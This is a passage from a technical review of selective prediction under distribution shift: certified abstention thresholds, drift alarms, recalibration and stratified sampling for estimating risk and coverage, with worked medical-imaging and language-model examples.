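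Reweighting also doesn't change how cases are ranked. It can help a developer choose a better threshold, but if the confidence score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, no threshold will work well. Rabanser and Papernot conclude from their experiments that drift requires training methods designed to be robust to it.

### Engineering predictions under increasing drift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) show the limits of reweighting in a preprint on engineering data, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tested 12 methods that predict a number, such as the strength of concrete, with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In this subsection, the "hit rate" is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Regression has no right-or-wrong answers, but it raises the same question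 of whether a guarantee still holds after drift.

The experiments covered seven datasets and three levels of drift. At the lowest level, a random split made the training and test cases exchangeable. At the middle level, the test cases were concentrated at one end of the range of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped with the training cases. At the highest level, the test conditions were missing from the training data. For example, the system had to predict the strength of concrete older than any training specimen, or the remaining life of an engine with a new kind of fault.

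With a random split, the conformal methods had a hit rate of at least 94.6% on every dataset. At the highest level of drift, the average hit rates of the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 40% and 75%. Improvements from tuning on old data had a correlation of only 0.04 with improvements under this drift. A developer who picks the best method on familiar data may therefore gain nothing once conditions change substantially.

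The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, uses importance weights and can abstain. It also gives the new case a weight, and returns a useful interval only if the calibration cases hold at least 95% of the total weight. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1, this condition fails when the new case's weight exceeds 5.2, because 99/(99 + 5.2) is 95%. So the method abstains on inputs that are much more common now than during calibration.

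At the highest level of drift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the inputs lay wholly outside the old range. Its hit rate on the cases it answered was generally close to 95%, but only 67% on the few concrete specimens among them. Abstaining so often is reasonable when the calibration data contain almost nothing relevant, though it leaves engineers with few predictions.

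Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced these abstentions much. At the middle level of drift, Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for most datasets because they had created the drift themselves. The method abstained as often with exact weights as with estimated ones, because a few calibration cases had most of the weight. In their design, a calibration case two standard deviations above the mean has about 400 times the weight of a case two standard deviations below it.

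One dataset contained a year of readings from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street. The researchers trained the methods on readings from before 1 December 2004 and tested them on later ones. For each measured variable, at most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the earlier range, so the inputs looked similar to the training data. But cold weather and sensor ageing had changed how the readings related to the actual carbon monoxide level. In this situation, weighted conformal prediction gives finite intervals instead of abstaining, even though its guarantee does not apply.

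A random split of the same readings would have hidden the problem by putting winter days in both the training and test sets. A random split can hide the same problem in malware detection by training a detector on later variants of the programs it is tested on. To test a classifier for use over time, researchers should train it on the oldest cases, calibrate it on later ones, and report coverage and selective risk separately for each period after that.

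### Certifying a threshold for a new population

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Certify or Refuse*, ask how much data a developer needs to guarantee both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage after the inputs have changed. The developer has labelled cases from the old population and unlabelled cases from the new one. The procedure returns a threshold that meets both requirements with a stated confidence, or returns none.

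The developer can check coverage by running the system on the unlabelled new cases and counting its answers. Checking the risk requires labels, which exist only for the old cases, so the developer reweights those cases to match the new population. With a risk cap of α, a wrong answer on a case of weight w adds w(1 − α) to a total, a right answer subtracts wα, and an abstention adds nothing. The selective risk in the new population is at most α exactly when the expected total is zero or less.

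The amount of data needed depends on how ambitious the floor is. Let β be the floor, and let s be the difference between β and the highest coverage at which the risk in the new population stays within the cap. Let κ be the least amount by which the error rate of the cases just before that limit exceeds α. If κ is small, admitting more of these cases hardly changes the risk, so it takes many labels to find out where the limit is. Apart from constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

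labelled old cases: β/(κs)²

unlabelled new cases: β/s²

If the floor is 60%, the highest feasible coverage is 70%, and κ is 0.1, the formulas give 6,000 labelled and 60 unlabelled cases, though the omitted constants make the real numbers larger. Raising the floor to 65% halves s and more than quadruples both numbers. In simulations designed to match the theory, the number of labelled cases grew almost exactly in proportion to 1/s². In two other sets of simulations, it grew somewhat more slowly.

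A developer who knows the weights can achieve these rates. Liu and colleagues prove that no procedure works in every case if the developer knows only that the weights stay below some limit. In their proof, the risk cap and the coverage floor are both 50%. For any sample size, there is a population in which coverage could be 25 percentage points above the floor, yet every valid procedure fails at least half the time to certify a threshold. The weights cannot be learned from a finite sample because they may differ for every possible input.

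In the usable version of their method, the developer therefore divides the inputs into groups in advance and adds the assumption that all inputs in a group have the same weight. The method estimates each weight by comparing how often old and new inputs fall into that group, then tightens the risk test to allow for errors in these estimates.

They audited both versions in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each and a 95% confidence level. The version with known weights certified thresholds in 583 settings, and the usable version in only 8. Neither certified a threshold that broke its risk cap or coverage floor in any run. A plug-in method, which treats the estimates as exact, certified thresholds in all 1,024 settings, but its failure rate was significantly above the permitted level in 662 of them.

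The number for the usable version is low because that version needs a lot of data. In one setting, the version with known weights began to certify thresholds with 4,096 cases and did so in every run with 16,384. The usable version needed 524,288 cases to begin certifying thresholds and 1,048,576 to do so in every run. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights may not account for the whole difference.

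Using more groups makes the equal-weights assumption more plausible but requires more data. With about a million cases, the usable version certified a threshold in every run with four groups, in 72% of runs with eight, and in none with 16 or more. Liu and colleagues also simulated drift within the groups, as in the example where all the hard cases became worse. The usable version then certified thresholds that broke the requirements, and nothing in its output showed the problem.

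They also tested the usable version on a real change of domain. Language models answered questions about passages of text, with SQuAD as the old population and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, as the new one. With a risk cap of 10% and a coverage floor of 60%, the procedure returned no threshold in any of 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B or any of 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A method that certifies so rarely might well have returned nothing even if a suitable threshold had existed. The labels of the NewsQA questions, which the researchers examined afterwards, are better evidence that none existed. At a risk of 10%, the highest coverage was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even with risk capped at 20%, DeepSeek reached only 52.5% coverage. More calibration data would therefore not have helped, and the developer would have needed a better model or a lower coverage floor.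 The plug-in method reported a suitable threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, but the actual risk was 27.8%.

### Certified thresholds and alarms in a stream of cases

Most developers cannot label hundreds of thousands of cases, so they may keep the old threshold and watch for signs of drift. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (*SHIFT-JEV*, preprint, 2026) tested this approach with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a news article. They trained two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, three times each with different random seeds.

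The researchers used learn-then-test to certify thresholds for a selective risk of at most 10%, with 90% confidence. The calibration data came from four familiar tasks and two datasets meant to represent drift. They then applied the thresholds unchanged in nine new environments, which included unfamiliar subjects, different class frequencies and reworded options. They tested three trained models of each size in every environment, for a total of 27 tests per model size.

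| Confidence score | Coverage, 0.6B | Tests above 10% risk, 0.6B | Coverage, 4B | Tests above 10% risk, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 43.4% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 5 of 27 |
| Score trained to predict errors | 37.9% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 3 of 27 |

Both scores were certified the same way, yet the simpler one broke the cap three times as often on the smaller model. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a given probability means different things depending on the number of options. The trained score takes that number into account. On two of the datasets, no threshold could have helped much, because even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

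Another test measured how quickly different alarms detect a change. Each simulated stream had 200 familiar cases followed by 200 from a changed environment. Alarms that responded to unusual inputs detected almost all changes of subject within about a dozen cases. But alarms based on inputs or confidence detected at most 1% of the changes in class frequencies, because each article still looked familiar and the model was as confident as before.

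An alarm that counted how often the model chose each option detected 95% of these changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. Its false-alarm rates on unchanged streams were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%. The alarm detects shifts in how often each answer appears, such as the rise in "fluid" answers in the X-ray example.

The streams also show that risk can differ even when coverage is nearly the same. In one environment, the most common news topic was ten times as frequent as the rarest, and in another it was 100 times as frequent. With the larger model, coverage after the change was 93.2% in the first environment and 93.5% in the second, but selective risk was 6.1% in the first and 8.6% in the second. The risk exceeded 10% in 4% of streams in the first environment and 20% in the second.

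After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold, which usually reduced the risk. In the second news environment, the share of streams with risk above 10% fell from 20% to zero. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the share for the larger model fell only from 100% to 84%, because its confidence in wrong answers was too high for the stricter threshold to work well. In one environment with the smaller model, the stricter threshold cut coverage from 14% to 5% and slightly raised the risk of the remaining answers. An alarm is a reason to collect labels, because a stricter threshold is only a temporary precaution.

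### Recalibration after each change

Saeed and colleagues also adapted the models to three new datasets in turn and then certified a new threshold for each, using 160 labelled cases held out from training. The table gives the results for one trained model of each size, with a risk cap of 10%. The final column shows how well the models still performed on the original tasks.

| | Customer requests to a bank | Financial news | Requests with some outside the list of options | Original tasks |
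|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 0.6B | 0% | 1.2% | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Selective risk, 0.6B | no answers | 40% | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Coverage, 4B | 0% | 7.3% | 67.0% | 85.7% |
| Selective risk, 4B | no answers | 27.3% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

Recalibration clearly helped on the requests, where the threshold certified on the original tasks had allowed no answers, but it failed on the financial news. Certifying a risk below 10% at 90% confidence requires at least 22 error-free answers, or 14% of 160 cases, so no threshold with coverage as low as that on the financial news should have passed. The system chooses a threshold by comparing each input with the known datasets, so it may have applied one certified for a different dataset.

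The 11.6% error rate on the original tasks is weaker evidence of failure, because about 30 errors in 258 answers is consistent with a true risk of 10%. Saeed and colleagues themselves call certification with 160 cases fragile.

Recalibrating often also raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. If ten independent certificates each have a 10% chance of being wrong, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To limit it, the developer has to divide the permitted chance of failure among the certificates, as they would among several thresholds on one calibration set, so each certificate needs more answers.

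The cases used for recalibration also have to resemble those that will arrive next. A clinic that can label 100 answers a month needs three months to collect the 299 needed to establish a risk below 1%, even if none is wrong. If its patients change noticeably every month, the oldest answers may already be misleading. Collecting over a shorter period gives more relevant cases but fewer of them, which supports only a weaker bound, so the clinic may have to accept a higher risk cap or have people review more of the answers.

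### Random samples of answered and refused cases

Labelling a random sample of recent answers gives an unbiased estimate of the current selective risk under any kind of drift, provided the labels are right. Suppose a clinic checks 200 randomly chosen answers every month and investigates if at least eight are wrong. It will investigate in about 4% of months if the risk is still 1.9%, and in about 86% if the risk has risen to 5.5%.

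Over a year without drift, this rule has a 38% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Checking a fresh sample before changing the system would prevent most unnecessary changes. A smaller rise in risk takes more labels to detect. If the true diagnosis becomes known only months later, the rise can't be detected until then either. Counts of inputs and answers are useful in the meantime because they are available immediately.

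The sample has to be random, because complaints reveal only the errors that someone noticed. Many organisations also get labels for refused cases at no extra cost, because a person has to decide them anyway, but these labels don't directly measure how often the system's answers are wrong. A clinic that relied on them could miss a steady rise in wrong diagnoses among the films the system does not refuse.

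The refused cases are still worth sampling if the system records the answer it would have given. Suppose the clinic checks 200 answered and 200 refused cases and finds that 11 of the answers given were wrong, a risk of 5.5%. If 80 of the withheld answers (40%) would have been wrong, the confidence score still separates right answers from wrong ones, and a stricter threshold may reduce the risk. If only 12 (6%) would have been wrong, the score hardly separates them, and the clinic probably needs a new score or a retrained classifier.

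Labels for refused cases also show when the threshold has become too strict. If only 1% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, the clinic could consider answering more cases. A sample of answered cases can't show this, because it covers the risk–coverage curve only up to the current coverage. To estimate the whole curve, the clinic must weight the answered and refused samples by the number of cases each represents, as with samples from different confidence bands.

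## What the test and calibration data must contain

A developer who wants to claim that a risk–coverage curve holds for a population has to write out the claim before collecting data, for example: "Of the answers this system gives on films sent to our three hospitals in 2027, at most 5% are wrong, and it answers at least 70% of the films." The test and calibration data then have to match each term in the claim.

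### Population, loss and unit of sampling

"Films sent to our three hospitals" includes children's films, misfiled hand X-rays and films that are too dark to read. A developer can restrict the claim to readable adult chest films, but the claim then depends on how well a filter removes the other films before they reach the system.

The developer also has to fix the loss beforehand, including the loss for partly wrong reports and for answers to hand films.

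The sampling unit is whatever the developer draws independently from the population, such as a patient, and it often includes more than one case. The 17,556 test spectra in *When should we trust the annotation?* come from 2,998 molecules, about six per molecule. If errors on spectra of the same molecule had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 5,100.

Repeated answers to the same question do not add units either. Rodriguez and Rohrbach had o3 answer each of the 191 questions in V* Bench five times, for 955 answers. With SIEVES as the confidence score, coverage at a 5% risk averaged 22.5% over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points. They point out that this deviation measures how much the answers to fixed questions vary. A new set of 191 questions would add variation that extra runs cannot reveal.

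### One operating point from four strata

Suppose the hospitals sort their films into four strata, and every answer is either right or wrong. At one threshold, the system performs as follows:

| Stratum | Share of cases | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of all answers | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 90% | 1% | 85% | 19% |
| Hard but supported | 15% | 50% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
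| Out of domain | 10% | 15% | 100% | 2% | 45% |
| Partial failure | 5% | 40% | 30% | 3% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 74% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage is 0.63 + 0.075 + 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.74. The errors add up to 0.0063 + 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.006 = 0.0333 of all cases, so selective risk is 0.0333/0.74 = 4.5%. A test on ordinary cases alone would have given 90% coverage and 1% risk.

Out-of-domain films account for only 2% of the answers but 45% of the errors. If the system answered half as many of these films, the overall risk would fall to 3.5%. Halving the error rate on ordinary films would lower the overall risk only to 4.1%, although ordinary films are seven times as common.

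The system refuses 26% of all cases. More than half of these refusals (14.5% of all cases) are on films that are either ordinary or hard but supported, which a competent reader could have settled from the film alone.

### The share of each stratum

The combined figures depend on the shares as much as on the system. If nobody knows exactly how common out-of-domain films are, and ordinary films make up the difference, the result could be any of these:

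| Out-of-domain share | Ordinary share | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 78% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 70% | 74% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 67% | 7.1% |

A 5% cap holds in the first two rows and fails in the third. Labelling more films within each stratum would not narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about the mix of strata.

Replacing one percentage point of ordinary films with out-of-domain films raises the risk by about 0.24 points, compared with about 0.18 for partial failures and 0.07 for hard but supported films. The developer should therefore measure the out-of-domain share most carefully.

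A random sample of incoming films, sorted by stratum, is enough to estimate the shares. Finding 10 out-of-domain films among 100 gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%, nearly as wide as the range in the table. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point takes about 3,500 films. Sorting films is cheaper than diagnosing them, since a clerk can recognise a film of a hand. The share of hard but supported films will cost more to estimate because only an expert can identify them.

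Researchers often choose the shares of in-domain and out-of-domain inputs themselves. *MARVEL* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar medical images, draws its risk–coverage curves from equal numbers of each. This makes methods easy to compare, because a perfect one would have no errors up to a coverage of 0.5, but the curve does not estimate risk in a clinic. With equal numbers, the system above would have a selective risk of 17.8% instead of 4.5%.

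The mix of inputs can also affect which confidence score looks best. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) raised the share of inputs with mismatched parts from 25% to 75%. AURC got worse, which the paper attributes mainly to the larger number of unreliable cases. One component of its confidence score got closer to chance at separating right from wrong answers, while another improved substantially.

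### Natural proportions or a stratified sample

The developer can label a random sample of incoming films, in which each stratum appears in its natural proportion. Alternatively, the developer can choose how many films to label from each stratum and weight the results by the true shares, as with the routine and hard films earlier. Repeating the weighted calculation at every threshold gives the combined curve. The weights are essential. If the developer labelled 1,000 films from each stratum and pooled them without weights, the system would make 319 errors in 1,950 answers, a risk of 16.4%.

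Stratified sampling mainly helps with rare strata. In a natural sample of 4,000 films, the system would answer about 80 of the 200 partial failures and get 24 wrong, which gives a 95% interval of 20% to 41% for its risk on partial failures. With a stratified sample containing 1,000 partial failures, the interval is 26% to 35%.

The gain for the combined risk is smaller. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of a stratified accuracy estimate as the sum of each stratum's own variance multiplied by its squared share. Selective risk is a ratio, so the formula needs a small change. If C is the overall coverage and R the overall selective risk, then approximately:

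variance = (1/C²) Σ πₛ²Vₛ/nₛ

Here πₛ is the share of films in stratum s, nₛ is the number of those films that the developer labels, and Vₛ is the within-stratum variance of aᵢ(ℓᵢ − R), a quantity that is zero for an abstention. The variance of the estimate is lowest when nₛ is proportional to πₛ√Vₛ, a rule called Neyman allocation. For the hospitals, the developer would label about 1,830 ordinary, 800 hard, 940 out-of-domain and 430 partly failed films.

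| Design with 4,000 labelled films | Standard error of the combined risk | Partial failures answered |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 0.38 points | 80 |
| 1,000 per stratum, shares known exactly | 0.35 points | 400 |
| Neyman allocation, shares known exactly | 0.31 points | about 170 |
| Neyman allocation, shares estimated from 1,000 other films | 0.40 points | about 170 |

The last row shows the main reason to use a natural sample. A stratified sample provides no information about the shares, and if the shares come from a small survey, the combined estimate can be less precise than one from a plain random sample of the same size. With shares estimated from 10,000 films, the standard error would be 0.32 points.

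Neyman allocation also requires Vₛ, which is unknown before labelling. In their preprint *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) therefore keep each stratum in its natural proportion. Within each stratum, they give cases a higher probability of selection if the classifier seems likely to be wrong, and weight the results to correct for this. With 500 labels from a set of credit records, strata alone reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate by a factor of 1.11 compared with random sampling, and the combined method reduced it by a factor of 1.42. On one set of handwritten digits, strata alone did not help, but the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels. On another, favouring likely errors without strata worked better than the combined method.

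Sampling equal numbers from each stratum can be much more efficient when the loss gives a rare class more weight to make up for its rarity, as in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026). If a share π of cases belongs to that class and the unweighted losses vary equally in both classes, equal allocation is 1/(4π(1 − π)) times as efficient as natural proportions, or 5.3 times when π is 5%. Selective risk has no such extra weight, so the benefit for the hospitals is far smaller.

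A natural sample can also contain kinds of film that nobody thought to list, and it allows a simple guarantee. With 133 errors in 2,960 answers at a fixed threshold, the binomial upper bound on the combined risk is about 5.2% at 95% confidence. With 1,000 films per stratum, a developer could bound the error rate and coverage of each stratum separately and combine the eight bounds, but the resulting bound on the combined risk is about 6.7%, even if each stratum's share of films is known exactly. More specialised methods could reduce this difference.

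It is usually best to collect both a natural sample, which supports the combined claim, and extra films from the rare strata, which make the separate curves precise enough to use. The developer can find children's films from the patient's age, but cannot select hard films before someone has read them. For hard films, the developer can instead oversample by something already on record, such as the scanner or a first reader's note of doubt, and weight the films accordingly. Experts can then sort them into strata.

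### Separate cases for each purpose

The developer needs separate sets of cases to train the classifier, train the confidence score (if it is a separate model), choose the threshold and run the final test. Each patient should appear in only one set. The training sets can have any mix of cases that produces a good system, but the calibration and test sets need either the natural proportions of cases or known weights to correct for the difference. A threshold chosen for a 1% risk on ordinary films alone would produce a 4.5% risk at the hospitals.

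*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this uses up data. The system uses an ultrasound image of a thyroid lump to suggest no biopsy, recommend one or leave the case to a radiologist. Each fold of the five-fold cross-validation split the 5,000 images into 3,000 for training the networks, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for rescaling the probabilities, 400 for setting the thresholds and 1,000 for testing.

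Sadib and colleagues wanted at least 98% of the "no biopsy" suggestions to be for benign lumps, though they say this was a development target and not a guarantee. The 400 images used to set the threshold were too few for a strict guarantee. The system suggested no biopsy for 8.9% of images, or about 35 in 400, and even if all 35 suggestions were correct, they would establish only that the error rate is below 8.2% at 95% confidence. On the test images, 14 of the 443 lumps with this suggestion were malignant, an error rate of 3.2%.

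A developer with little data can use a method such as learn-then-test, whose guarantee doesn't require a separate test set. A test set from a later month or another hospital is still valuable, because it can show that the calibration cases differed from the new ones. If the developer changes the system after seeing the test result, those test cases become calibration cases, and the next version needs a new test set.

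### Out-of-domain cases in the calibration set

Whether the calibration set should include out-of-domain films is debatable, because future ones will differ from any that the developer has collected. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that none will arrive. On the other three strata, the hospitals' system has 81% coverage and 2.5% risk, so it would pass a 3% cap on risk and then have a risk of 4.5% in use.

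The argument against including them is that a threshold may reject hand films but not dental ones. Williams and colleagues' malware system answered 12% of samples from held-out groups on average, but 47% for one group. If the hospitals' system answered out-of-domain films at those rates, its overall risk would be 4.1% or 8.5%, respectively. A certificate based on hand films would therefore hold only if future films were of the same kinds and in the same proportions. If the collected films are harder to reject than later ones, the threshold will also be too strict, and the system will refuse ordinary films for no benefit.

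Known out-of-domain cases seem worth including when training the confidence score, since they modestly improved Kamath and colleagues' calibrator on other, unknown datasets. Using them to choose the threshold is also better than using no out-of-domain cases, but the developer should certify the in-domain risk separately, because that guarantee does not depend on guessing what other cases will arrive.

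The final test should include kinds of out-of-domain case that the developer used for neither purpose. If several kinds are known, the developer can leave out each in turn and report the full range of answer rates. The developer can also bound the risk without any out-of-domain data by assuming the worst case. If at most 10% of films are out of domain and the system answers all of them wrongly, its risk is at most (0.0183 + 0.1)/(0.725 + 0.1) = 14.3%. This bound is too high to be useful here, but it shows how much the claim depends on the system rejecting unfamiliar films.

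### Gaps that can and cannot be repaired

| Gap in the data | Effect on the curve | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No cases from a stratum | invalid for the whole population | collect cases or narrow the claim |
| Cases selected by hand or because the classifier failed on them | invalid | draw a random sample |
| Threshold chosen on the test cases, without a correction | invalid, usually too optimistic | test on new cases |
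| Planted errors in place of natural ones | invalid as an estimate of risk | label the system's own answers |
| Few cases from a stratum | wider uncertainty | label more of them |
| Shares known only roughly | wider uncertainty | survey incoming cases |
| Some answers impossible to check | a range instead of one value | trace a random sample of them |
| Several cases per patient, treated as independent | uncertainty that looks too small | recalculate by patient |
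| Strata in the wrong proportions | wrong until weighted | weight by the true shares |

Weighting fully corrects only the last gap, and only if the cases in each stratum are a random sample of that stratum. It cannot help if all the hard films in the sample come from one scanner and the hospitals use five. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses the same correction to train a classifier on a sample with the wrong mix when the true shares are known.

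Choosing "typical" cases by hand or by computer to save labels may bias the estimate. *Optimal Stratified Allocation* concludes that nobody can claim the estimate is unbiased if a fixed rule picks one representative from each cluster of similar cases.

The thyroid study shows how much weighting can change the selective risk. Malignant lumps made up 71.5% of its images, far more than in most clinics. If we count an unnecessary biopsy recommendation as an error, the published counts imply 162 errors in 3,443 automatic suggestions, a selective risk of 4.7%. The system answered 80% of the malignant cases, with a risk of 0.5%, and 40% of the benign ones, with a risk of 26%. In a clinic where 5% of lumps are malignant, the same rates would give a coverage of 42% and a risk of 23%.

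Almost all of those errors would be unnecessary biopsy recommendations. Sadib and colleagues report a similar effect. As the assumed share of malignant lumps falls from 70% to 5%, the share of biopsy recommendations that are for malignant lumps falls from 95% to 29%. They caution that the calculation holds the rates within each class fixed, although a clinic with fewer cancers may also see different kinds of lump.

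### A reporting standard

A report that claims a risk–coverage curve for a population should include:

- the population, the sources and dates of the cases, the unit of sampling and the loss;
- the share of each stratum, how the developer estimated it, and the combined risk at both ends of its plausible range;
- a curve for each stratum and a combined one, with uncertainty bands based on the unit of sampling;
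- the threshold at each claimed point, the data used to choose it, and the number of cases, answers and errors in each stratum;
- the share of supported cases that the system refused;
- the number of cases nobody could resolve, with the lowest and highest risk they allow.

For the hospitals' system, with 1,000 test films per stratum from different patients, the counts at the claimed point would look like this:

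| Stratum | Films | Answers | Errors | Selective risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Hard but supported | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | 5.8% to 10.7% |
| Out of domain | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 100% | fixed by the loss |
| Partial failure | 1,000 | 400 | 120 | 30% | 26% to 35% |
| Combined, weighted | 4,000 | 1,950 | 319 | 4.5% | 3.8% to 5.2% |

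The last interval assumes the shares are exact. The report should put the range of 3.4% to 7.1% beside it, since a reader who saw only the interval would think the risk was known much more precisely than it is. The report should also state whether the uncertainty bands hold at each coverage separately or for all thresholds at once. A developer who chooses a threshold from the curve needs bands that hold for all thresholds at once.

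Sadib and colleagues meet much of this standard. They keep the sets separate, report the number of malignant lumps in each outcome, and resample the threshold and test images together so that their intervals include uncertainty in the choice of thresholds. They also applied a fixed version of the system to 614 images from another dataset, where it left 83.7% to the radiologist. The unit of sampling is less certain because the main dataset's files contain no patient identifiers. Its creators say they kept one image per patient view, and the researchers found no duplicate images, but they could not rule out that some patients appear in both the training and test sets. Every image was also a crop around a lump that someone had already marked, so the test does not cover scans where the lump is missed or absent.

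*When should we trust the annotation?* chooses its threshold on one half of the test spectra and reports coverage and risk on the other. It also breaks the results down by the number of candidate molecules, which strongly affects how hard a spectrum is to identify. But the candidate list always includes the right molecule, and the paper describes the case where it is missing as an important open problem. If the right molecule were missing from a tenth of the lists in real use, and the system answered those cases as often as the others, a selective risk of 50% in the test would become 55%.

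Abnormal cells outnumber normal ones by almost three to one in Albzour and Lam's 917 images, whereas normal cells are the majority in a screening programme, and they warn against reading their results as estimates of screening performance. They also say that the 72.8% coverage before the first error is not a validated threshold for use in a clinic. Weighting by class could correct the imbalance if the images of each class were typical of screening, but validating a threshold requires new cases.
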